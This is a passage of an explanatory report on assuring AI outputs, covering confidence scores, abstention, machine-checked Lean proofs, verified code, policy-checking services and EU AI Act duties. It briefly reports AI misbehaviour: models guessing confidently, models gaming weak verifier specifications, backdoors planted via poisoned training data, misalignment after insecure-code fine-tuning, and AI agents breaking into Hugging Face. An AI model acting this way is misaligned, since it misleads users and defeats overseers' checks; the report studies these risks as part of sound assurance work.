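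The team also trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activations whether its answer would be correct. Combining this prediction with entropy usually improved the results, though not reliably for semantic entropy on the hardest medical questions. Training the classifier requires labelled answers. The researchers also caution that larger models and longer answers may behave differently.

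Xu and colleagues compared nine confidence scores on Gemma 3 4B. They measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is no better than chance. Asking the model whether its answer was true gave 50% to 70%, depending on the question set. Their own score, which tracks how strongly the parts of the network thought to store facts change its internal state, reached 71% to 86%. Even when they used this score to choose which questions the model answered, only 75% of its answers were correct, averaged over six question sets and different proportions of questions answered.

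In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) found little sign that a model has inside information about its own mistakes. They trained Llama 3 70B to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly, and its predictions were right 77.6% of the time. Qwen2.5 72B, trained to make the same predictions about Llama, was right 78.2% of the time. Llama answers 78.3% of these questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate.

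Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on a record of eight models' right and wrong answers to predict whether an answer would be correct. Its predictions beat Llama 3 70B's own confidence scores. With the error rate on answered questions held to 5%, using the predictions let the system answer 30% more questions. The predictor worked less well on new kinds of questions until the researchers recalibrated it with a small sample of them. A deployer could build such a checker from its own records without access to the model's weights.

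### Why models guess

Training could also teach a model to decline. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual tests discourage this. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It instead gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. An agreement score would probably have caught these guesses.

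Part of their explanation concerns the first stage of training, when the model learns to imitate text. The model has little chance to learn a fact that follows no pattern and appears only once in the training data. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a model fitted closely to the text will give wrong birthdays at least about 20% of the time. These errors are not inevitable, because a system can decline to answer. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the work, makes the same point.

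Later training could teach the model to decline, but most tests award one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 1% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.01, while declining scores zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers who select models by their scores on such tests will favour models that guess.

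Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in each question's instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is positive exactly when p, the chance of being right, exceeds the confidence target t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points for t = 0.9. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.2 at t = 0.5 and −3 at t = 0.9, so the model should answer in the first case and decline in the second. Kalai and colleagues want to add such targets to the main benchmarks, including SWE-bench, which tests software repairs. They expect separate hallucination tests to have little influence as long as the main rankings reward guessing.

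The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show how much of today's guessing is caused by the benchmarks. Developers choose their own training rewards and could penalise wrong answers however public rankings score them. The penalty also helps only if the model has a usable signal of when it is wrong, and the evidence on confidence scores suggests this signal is often weak. Xu and colleagues warn that rewarding "I don't know" too strongly can make a model decline to answer indiscriminately, and that few benchmarks exist for training it to decline well.

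Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that their targets are somewhat arbitrary, because the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error causes, and that harm varies between uses. They note that their scoring treats a wrong birthday and a wrong drug dose alike.

Recent models still guess often. The website Live in the Future reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, answered 57% of the questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test run by the evaluator Artificial Analysis. This was the highest score up to then. But its "hallucination rate", the share of the remaining questions that it answered wrongly instead of declining, was nearly 90%. The two figures imply that the model answered about 95% of all the questions and that its selective risk, the share of its answers that were wrong, was about 40%. Later models may decline more often.

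### Long answers and agents

Declining to answer suits short questions with one right answer. A long answer is often partly right, and withholding all of it also withholds the correct parts. If an answer contains ten claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. A system that required 90% confidence in the whole answer would decline to give it, even though on average fewer than one of its claims is false. Deleting individual claims is usually better in this case. It is also harder to judge whether a model's sampled answers agree with each other when they are long.

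An agent that carries out tasks has a further problem, because doing nothing can also cause harm. Suppose a wrong action costs L, declining costs c, and a correct action costs nothing. If the action has probability p of being right, the agent should act when

(1 − p) × L < c, that is, when p > 1 − c/L

If paying a false invoice costs £1,000 and paying a genuine one late costs £50, the agent should pay only when it is more than about 95% sure the invoice is genuine. If the late payment would shut down a warehouse and cost £800, it should pay when it is more than about 56% sure. A fixed limit on the selective risk doesn't distinguish between these cases.

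Declining also becomes more disruptive as tasks get longer. An agent that has an independent 5% chance of stopping to ask for help at each step will complete a 20-step task without stopping only 36% of the time. Stopping halfway can be worse than never starting, for example if the agent has moved half of a company's customer records to a new system. The operator therefore needs a safe state for the agent to stop in and a person who can take over. Geifman and El-Yaniv imagined a self-driving car that hands control back to its driver, who would need to be awake.

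## Answers that carry a proof a computer can check

Calibration and abstention can limit how often users see a wrong answer, but they can't show which answers are wrong. For some questions, a model can supply a proof with its answer, and a much simpler program can check the proof. A proof that passes the check guarantees that individual answer, however often the model errs. The guarantee requires a specification of what counts as correct.

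### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, concerns the zeta function, whose zeros are closely connected with the distribution of the prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs. Alpöge published no conventional paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

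The specification is very short. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, defines the hypothesis as follows, for every complex number s:

ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ −2, −4, −6, … and s ≠ 1 ⇒ the real part of s is 1/2

The condition s ≠ 1 is a technicality. The zeta function is infinite at 1, but a Lean function must have a value at every input, so Mathlib assigns one by convention and the definition excludes that point.

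#### How the kernel checks a step

Most programming languages give each value a type, such as number or text, and reject a program that multiplies two pieces of text. Lean treats every mathematical statement as a type and a proof of the statement as an expression of that type. A small program called the kernel works out the expression's type and compares it with the statement.

Suppose f is a proof that A implies B, and g is a proof that B implies C. In Lean, f is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The following expression then proves that A implies C:

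fun a => g (f a)

The kernel checks it from the inside out:

1. It assumes that a is a proof of A.
2. The function f accepts proofs of A, so f a is a proof of B.
3. The function g accepts proofs of B, so g (f a) is a proof of C.
4. The whole expression turns a proof of A into a proof of C, which matches the statement.

If the author had written g a instead, the kernel would reject the proof, because g needs a proof of B.

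Long proofs consist of steps like these, but users and AI models write only short commands, which other parts of Lean expand into full expressions. Those parts are large and may contain bugs, but users don't have to trust them because the kernel checks their output. Translation validation similarly checks the output of an untrusted compiler.

#### What people checked

The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They followed four questions from *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard.

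| Question | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement express the Riemann hypothesis? | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's definition | Yes |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it | No errors |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's definition | Exact match |
| Is the proof valid? | Several checkers, written in different programming languages, examined an exported copy | Valid |

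The export matters because the exported file contains only data. Lean code can run programs while it compiles, so a malicious proof could try to tamper with the checking.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and Lean's kernel accepted every one. A second, independently written kernel called nanoda checked the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the main results depend. The main results include the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function. Rubinstein ran these checks with Claude Code, an agent from the company whose model had found the proof. This is less of a concern because the scripts are public and many other people reached the same result.

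On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, also written with Claude. Rubinstein's team confirmed the next day that it proves exactly the same theorems, and six kernels accepted it.

Checking such a proof takes far less computation than finding one. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the exported file is 62 gigabytes and that one checker went through it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a 64-thread machine.

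Mathematicians still don't understand the argument well. Rubinstein's guide to it, a 265-page draft written with three AI systems, reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims but proves none of them outright. It refers readers to the Lean code for some of the missing steps. The checks therefore establish that the theorem is true without explaining why.

#### Why nobody needed the training record

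None of these checks used any information about Claude's training data, code or weights. Even if Claude had picked up a hidden trait from a teacher model or learned from poisoned documents, the kernel would have applied the same rules to each step. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* classes all unreviewed AI-generated proofs as "malicious", meaning that users should check them as if the author were trying to cheat, and a check that can withstand cheating doesn't require evidence that the author is honest.

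### What users of a Lean proof must still trust

Anyone relying on such a proof must trust the checker, and in 2026 Lean's kernel turned out to have bugs. In July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", written with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. The official kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of another checker, nanoda. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces this to two unrelated bugs. The official kernel failed to check one part of a definition, and the proof put an expression there that the older nanoda wrongly accepted. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour after someone reported the kernel bug.

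Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival system Isabelle, wrote in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that got past a kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported several such cases. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used a cybersecurity AI to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. But Lean's release notes describe another bug where nanoda accepted the false proof too. A second checker clearly helps, but its failures aren't independent of the kernel's.

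A stronger remedy is to prove the checker correct. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that Breitner built with Claude. It comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent. The official kernel checked this proof, so con-leche still depends partly on that kernel. The proof also doesn't cover the compiler and other software needed to run con-leche. Because a bug in one language's compiler is unlikely to exist in another's, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a second programming language, Rust, and a verification tool to prove that the two versions match.

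Users must also trust the axioms, the statements that Lean accepts without proof. An author could add the desired theorem as an axiom, so Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on. The Riemann proof uses only the three standard ones. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, the second lets a proof choose an element from any non-empty collection, and the third lets it treat equivalent objects as equal. A contradiction in Lean's logic would affect far more than one proof. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) notes that this logic is free of contradictions if and only if ordinary set theory remains so when infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals" are added. These are infinite sizes so large that the ordinary axioms can't prove they exist.

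#### Does the formal statement match what people mean?

The formal statement is usually the weakest point. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake is harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement. Mistakes are dangerous when they make a statement easier to prove. For example, any claim about all numbers that are both below 3 and above 5 can be proved, because no such number exists. *ProofGate*, by Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, argues that the published scores of AI theorem provers mix such empty problems with real successes.

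For the Riemann hypothesis, this risk is very small. The formal statement is one line long and uses standard definitions. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had reported it the year before, so nobody could have adapted it to suit the proof. Other theorems need far more definitions. The company Axiom has published a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest definitions.

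A Lean file may also prove less than the paper it accompanies. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that in about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but someone who heard only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume so.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that when AI translates a proof from ordinary mathematical prose into Lean, it may replace a faulty argument with a different one that works. The theorem is then proved, but this doesn't show that the original argument was right. They found such a mismatch between the prose and Lean arguments in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. This objection doesn't affect the Riemann proof, because Alpöge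 released the Lean code as the proof itself.

### Programs that come with proofs

The same approach works for code that AI writes. The most widely used tools are Dafny, a language designed for verification, Verus, which checks programs in Rust, and Lean. Here is a Dafny program that finds the largest number in a list of doses:

```
method Largest(xs: seq<nat>) returns (r: nat)
  requires |xs| > 0
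  ensures forall x :: x in xs ==> x <= r
  ensures r in xs
{
  r := xs[0];
  for i := 1 to |xs|
    invariant r in xs
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < i ==> xs[j] <= r
  {
    if xs[i] > r { r := xs[i]; }
  }
}
```

The lines that begin with "requires" and "ensures" are the specification. The list must not be empty, no number in it may exceed the result, and the result must be in the list. The "invariant" lines help with the proof. Dafny checks whether they hold before the loop starts, whether each pass preserves them, and whether they imply the specification when the loop ends. It turns each claim into a logical formula, and an automatic solver searches for a counterexample, much as Reluplex did for the collision-avoidance networks. If no counterexample exists, the program is correct for every non-empty list.

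Now suppose the author forgets the line "ensures r in xs". The following program then meets the specification:

r := the sum of all the numbers in xs

The doses can't be negative, so their sum is at least as large as each of them. A program that returns the sum therefore has a valid proof that it meets this requirement, even though it returns 10 instead of 5 for doses of 2, 3 and 5. A user who saw only the word "verified" would have no reason to suspect a problem. The full specification rules out this program because it also requires the result to be in the list, and only the largest dose meets both requirements.

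Weak specifications are a particular risk when a model writes both the code and the specification, or when training rewards it for every program that passes the verifier. A reviewer can test a specification by running the verifier on deliberately wrong programs. If one passes, the specification is too weak.

#### How well models write verified code

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave language models 12,504 formal specifications and asked them to write a program for each, with a proof that the program meets the specification. The models succeeded on 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks. Dafny and Verus find most of the proof automatically, while Lean requires the model to write more of it. On an older and easier Dafny test, the best score had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year.

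*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) also tested whether models can write the specification, using 189 Lean tasks. Given one attempt per task, the best general-purpose model wrote a specification that was neither too weak nor too strong about half the time and completed fewer than 5% of the proofs.

These figures are out of date, at least for proofs. According to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and ran to 500,000 lines. In 2026, Anthropic's models produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Specifications haven't become easier to check in the same way, because someone still has to decide whether they express what people want.

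The checker con-leche shows that AI, under close supervision, can now write a useful program together with its proof. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

But con-leche's specification covers only one kind of error, accepting a false theorem. A checker that rejected every proof would satisfy it, just as a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy CompCert's. Sutherland ran into this limitation on the day of the Riemann release, when the version of con-leche supplied with Lean could not check the proof because it did not support one of the definitions. He had to use a newer version.

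Errors can also lie outside the proved part of a program. AI translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved the result correct. A later search for bugs found none in the proved code but two elsewhere. One was in a part that had no specification, and it let an attacker make the program stop working. The other was a memory error in the C++ software that runs compiled Lean programs. CompCert's reported bugs were also outside the proved code.

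### Checking ordinary language against a policy

Most answers from language models are in ordinary language, which no proof checker can read. Amazon sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that first translates the text into logic. It works as follows:

1. A company uploads a document, such as its rules on parental leave. A language model turns it into variables and logical rules, and staff can review and correct them.
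2. When a chatbot answers a customer or employee, language models translate the question and the answer into the same variables.
3. A solver determines whether the answer follows from the rules and the facts in the question.

Let P be the rules, A the stated facts and C the chatbot's claim. If P and A are consistent with each other, the possible results are:

| Solver's finding | Result |
|---|---|
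| P, A and "not C" can't all be true | The claim follows from the policy |
| P, A and C can't all be true | The claim contradicts the policy |
| Either is possible | The policy doesn't settle the claim |

The third step is as rigorous as the Dafny proofs. The first two steps have no proof behind them, and small differences in translation can change the result. Suppose the policy reads "Full-time employees with 12 months' service may take parental leave". One possible translation is

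full-time and months ≥ 12 ⇒ eligible

An employee who works part-time and has 14 months' service asks about leave, and the chatbot replies that they are eligible. Under this rule, the policy doesn't settle whether the reply is correct, because it describes who is eligible but doesn't exclude anyone else. If the translator reads "may" as "only these employees may", the implication holds in both directions and the reply contradicts the policy. The company probably meant the second reading, but the sentence allows both. In the theoretical part of their paper, which concerns the same problem, Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and company policies are usually less precise than mathematics.

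When Amazon made the service generally available in August 2025, it advertised "up to 99% verification accuracy". Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), a team at Amazon, describe the method in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. The system translates each answer several times and compares the translations to catch some of the errors. On the team's test questions, it reached more than 99% "soundness", which they equate with a false-positive rate close to zero, meaning that it rarely confirmed a claim it should not have.

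This claim is about an average, so it doesn't prove that any particular translation is right, and it may not hold for another company's policy. Repeating the translation won't expose a misreading that all the translations share, just as ten matching answers didn't reveal Gemini's consistent mistakes on TriviaQA.

Buyers also need to know how many correct answers the service confirms. Suppose a chatbot gives 900 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, and the service confirms one of the wrong ones, a false-positive rate of 1%. If it also confirms 450 of the correct answers, about one in 450 confirmed answers is wrong. If it confirms only 45 of them, one in 46 is wrong, although the false-positive rate is still 1%.

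The service is still useful where a company has clear written rules, because staff can read the logical version of those rules and correct a bad translation once, which fixes it for all later answers. They can't do the same for the translation of every new question.

### Models trained to prove their answers

A model can also learn to produce answers in a form that an existing checker accepts. Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum (2024) call such models self-proving in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*. They fix a verification program first and then train the model to pass its checks.

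Their example is the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two given numbers. For 391 and 299 it is 23. To prove this, the model also supplies two whole numbers, −3 and 4, and the verifier checks three things:

- 23 divides 391.
- 23 divides 299.
- −3 × 391 + 4 × 299 = 23.

The first two checks show that 23 is a common divisor. The third shows that it is the greatest one, because any number that divides both 391 and 299 also divides the left side, so it divides 23 and can't be larger than 23. The verifier therefore rejects every wrong answer, whichever model produced it.

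Hammond and Adam-Day give the general definitions for a verifier that may use randomness. Let ε and ε′ be small probabilities:

Completeness: if the claim is true, an honest prover convinces the verifier with probability at least 1 − ε

Soundness: if the claim is false, the verifier rejects it with probability at least 1 − ε′, whatever the prover does

Soundness is a property of the verifier and holds for every input, but a trained model's success rate has to be measured. Amit and colleagues tested a small transformer on random pairs of numbers up to 10,000. It gave the right answer about 99% of the time, but after training on examples of accepted proofs it could prove only 60% of its answers. Reinforcement learning that rewarded accepted proofs raised this to 78%. Training on examples that also showed the intermediate steps of the calculation raised it to 96%.

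In the terms used for abstention, a system that shows only proved answers would have an answer rate of 96% and a selective risk of zero. The answer rate is an average and could fall if users asked about much larger numbers, but the selective risk, unlike a conformal error rate, would stay at zero because the verifier's soundness doesn't depend on where the questions come from.

Even a model that answers correctly 99.9% of the time doesn't provide the same assurance as a proof a computer can check. The trained verifiers that Hammond and Adam-Day study don't provide it either. They are meant for tasks where it is impractical to write the formal specification that a fixed verifier needs.

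### Where a specification exists

Few everyday requests have a complete specification, but many have parts that a program can check.

| Task | What a program can check | What remains a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | The whole proof | Whether the formal statement is the intended one |
| Writing a sorting or compression program | The relation between input and output | Whether the specification omits something important, such as speed |
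| Calculating a benefit under written rules | That the amount follows from the rules and facts | Whether the rules were translated correctly and the facts are true |
| Summarising a contract | That quotations, names and sums match the original | Whether the summary keeps what matters to the reader |
| Advising a patient | That a dose is within a listed range and no listed interaction applies | Whether the treatment suits this patient |

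In the last two rows, a model could pass every check and still give a bad answer. A summary might quote a contract accurately but leave out the clause that lets the other party cancel.

One way to extend proof to such tasks is to let the specification refer to a person's judgement. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) considers an AI system that drafts an assessment of whether an employee is fit to work at heights. The employer wants proof that the assessment is right, and the employee wants to keep their medical records private. Whether the assessment is right depends partly on how a physician would judge those records, so the paper treats the physician as an "oracle", a source that the computation can query but whose reasoning nobody can inspect.

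They prove that no method can achieve both for every computation of this kind, even if the employer spends much more time checking. This is because a verifier has to ask the oracle the question again to confirm its answer, and the question may reveal the private data. They solve this by having the physician digitally sign each judgement. The AI system can then prove, without showing the records, that its conclusion follows from judgements the physician really made. A laboratory could sign its test results in the same way.

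With signatures, the proof covers everything except the judgements. The employer has to trust that the physician signed only honest answers and kept the signing key safe. If the physician misjudged the employee's condition, the proof would still pass.

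## The EU AI Act: what developers must show

The EU's AI Act mostly requires process assurance and some test results. No law could require proof that each hiring decision is right, because nobody can write a complete specification of a good one. A few of the Act's rules apply to individual outputs, but they concern where an output came from or what kind of material it is.

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans some uses of AI, regulates "high-risk" systems in fields such as hiring and credit, and has separate rules for general-purpose models, which other companies build products on.

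Suppose a firm sells employers a recruitment assistant that reads applications, scores each candidate from 0 to 100 and writes a short summary for the recruiter. The firm built the assistant on a language model that belongs to another company. Under the Act, the firm is the provider of the assistant, the other company is the provider of the model, and an employer who uses the assistant is a deployer.

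The assistant is high-risk. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives the example of a tool that scores and ranks CVs, which is high-risk even if recruiters can overrule it. A tool that only schedules interviews or confirms a professional licence is exempt because it does not influence who gets the job. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* explains that a system whose output heavily influences who advances is still high-risk when a human recruiter is formally responsible for the decision.

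### The duties, sorted by what they concern

| Duty | What the provider must show | What the evidence concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | It has identified foreseeable risks, reduced them and tested the result | Process |
| Data governance | Its data are relevant and representative enough, and it has looked for bias | Process |
| Quality management | It has written procedures for design, testing and changes | Process |
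| Technical documentation | How it built and tested the system | Process and test results |
| Logging | The system automatically records relevant events | Individual uses, without judging them |
| Accuracy | The level is "appropriate" and the instructions state it | Average performance |
| Marking | Generated content carries a sign that AI made it | Origin of each output |
| Ban on "nudification" | The system has safeguards against certain sexual images | Category of output |

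The first six apply to high-risk systems. The last two apply more widely.

### What the firm must produce

The technical documentation contains most of this evidence. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists its minimum contents. The firm has to describe each development step, including how it used and modified the supplier's model, and state what the system optimises for. It must also include test logs and reports dated and signed by the responsible people, a description of its risk management, and a plan for monitoring the assistant after sale.

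The annex also requires "datasheets" on the training data, a term from machine-learning research. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every data set come with a document, like the data sheet of an electronic component, recording who collected the data, how, and why. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, which state a model's intended uses and report its test results separately for different groups of people. Annex IV similarly requires the firm to report accuracy for the specific groups on which it intends the assistant to be used. Both kinds of document began as voluntary good practice, but much of their content will become legally required for high-risk systems.

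The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum figure. The firm must declare the level in the instructions, along with the measure it used. Suppose the firm compares the assistant with experienced recruiters on 1,000 past applications, and they agree on whether to shortlist the applicant in 92% of cases. The firm can declare 92%, but this is only an average across the applications, and it treats the recruiters' choices as correct.

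Results for groups can be much less certain than the overall figure. If 30 of the 1,000 candidates have a disability and the assistant gets three of them wrong, its measured error rate for this group is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 27%. Annex IV sets no minimum sample size and doesn't require a confidence interval. The Act would allow the firm to go further by letting the assistant decline doubtful cases and declaring an upper bound on the selective risk (the error rate among the cases it does score), but it doesn't require this.

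Article 15 also requires resilience against attacks and, where appropriate, measures against planted training data. The firm can protect its own data but can't inspect the supplier's, where some 250 planted documents could create a hidden trigger. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in both this article and the matching duty for the largest models. The Commission's science service, the JRC (2023), warned that some high-risk systems based on new AI techniques may be unable to meet the cybersecurity requirement.

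### Who checks the firm's evidence

Before selling the assistant, the firm must carry out a conformity assessment, the procedure by which a provider shows that a product meets the legal requirements. For recruitment systems, the European Commission's *Article 43* prescribes "internal control", which means that the firm assesses itself. It takes three steps, as set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*:

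1. The firm verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
2. It examines its own technical documentation to decide whether the assistant complies.
3. It verifies that its design and development process matches the documentation.

It then signs a declaration of conformity. No outsider has to see the evidence before the product goes on sale.

Some other systems need a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. The European Commission's *Annex VII* requires this body to examine the quality management system and the technical documentation. The body can also demand further tests, run its own if the provider's are inadequate and, as a last resort, obtain access to the trained model. Of the uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, only biometric systems such as face recognition can need this procedure, and their providers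 can choose self-assessment if they fully apply suitable harmonised standards. AI in products such as medical devices follows the assessment rules for those products. The Commission can extend outside assessment to recruitment.

Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. They are meant to turn words like "appropriate" into specific tests and procedures. A provider that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume it complies with whatever the standard covers unless they find evidence that it doesn't. Without such a standard, the provider must describe and defend its own solution.

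These standards are late, and so are many of the national authorities. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, gives both delays as reasons for postponing the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review.

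If the firm starts selling the assistant before December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply only once it significantly changes the design. Switching to a new language model would probably count as such a change, and suppliers regularly retire old models, so the exemption may not last long. After the first assessment, any substantial modification requires a new assessment.

### What the firm can demand from its supplier

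The firm needs information about a model that it did not train. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, suppliers of general-purpose models already have to give companies that build on them enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum:

- the tasks and kinds of system the model is meant for, and its acceptable uses
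- its architecture and number of weights
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the type and origin of the training, testing and validation data, and how the supplier selected them

The list contains no test results or error rates. The firm could argue that it can't understand the model's limitations without them, but the supplier may withhold trade secrets. The supplier must document its evaluation results, but it does so for regulators, who can see them on request.

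From December 2027, the firm will have a stronger claim. The European Commission's *Article 25* requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to specify in writing the information, technical access and help necessary for the provider to comply. The Omnibus extended this requirement to suppliers of AI models and introduced fines for breaches. But the two companies still have to negotiate what "necessary" means, and a small recruitment firm has little leverage over a frontier developer. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) also points out that real supply chains are often far more complex than the roles in the Act. For instance, the firm might rent the model through a cloud company that knows little about its training.

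If the firm instead turns a finished general-purpose chatbot into a recruitment tool, the chatbot's provider must hand over documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing. The provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating beforehand that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one.

If the firm fine-tuned the model on past applications, it would become the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the modification were large enough. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* describes Commission guidance from July 2025, which sets the guideline figure at one third of the computation used to train the original. Fine-tuning a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B once on 6,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each would take less than a millionth of the computation used to train it. Yet fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code made GPT-4o give harmful answers on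 unrelated subjects, so computation is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Even below the threshold, the firm would still be responsible for the assistant under the high-risk rules.

Even with all these documents, the supplier doesn't have to provide cryptographic evidence that it trained the model as declared, or show that the model picked up no hidden traits from a teacher model. The firm doesn't have to prove that a candidate's score is right or that the summary of her CV is true.

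### Duties of the model's supplier

Article 53 also requires suppliers to have a copyright policy and to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format. For web-scraped text, a supplier lists the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken, and smaller companies list fewer. Readers can therefore find out whether a newspaper's site was a major source, but not whether the model was trained on a particular page. Suppliers of openly released models don't have to provide the technical documentation or the information for downstream firms, unless the model poses "systemic risk".

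The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of training computation is

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.8 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations, almost four times the threshold. Suppliers of models above the threshold must also evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. These duties add evidence about performance, but it concerns dangers such as help with cyberattacks, and little of it measures ordinary accuracy.

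The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how suppliers can meet their duties. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all suppliers, and its safety and security chapter is for those whose models pose systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, and suppliers can rely on the code until a harmonised standard exists. But unlike a harmonised standard, the code gives no presumption of conformity, as the Omnibus confirms. A supplier that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that it complies by other means.

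The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, restrict access to the market, and fine suppliers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The power to evaluate matters most here because it lets the Commission test a model instead of relying on the supplier's documents.

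So far the Commission has mainly asked suppliers for information. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Suppliers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their additional duties. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports more than 30 recipients and two lines of inquiry, one on safety and one on copyright and transparency.

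The requests followed the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. A member of the European Parliament complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. In September, a Commission spokesman warned that "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The AI Office has also opened a channel through which companies such as the recruitment firm can complain about a supplier's documentation.

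### Rules that reach the outputs

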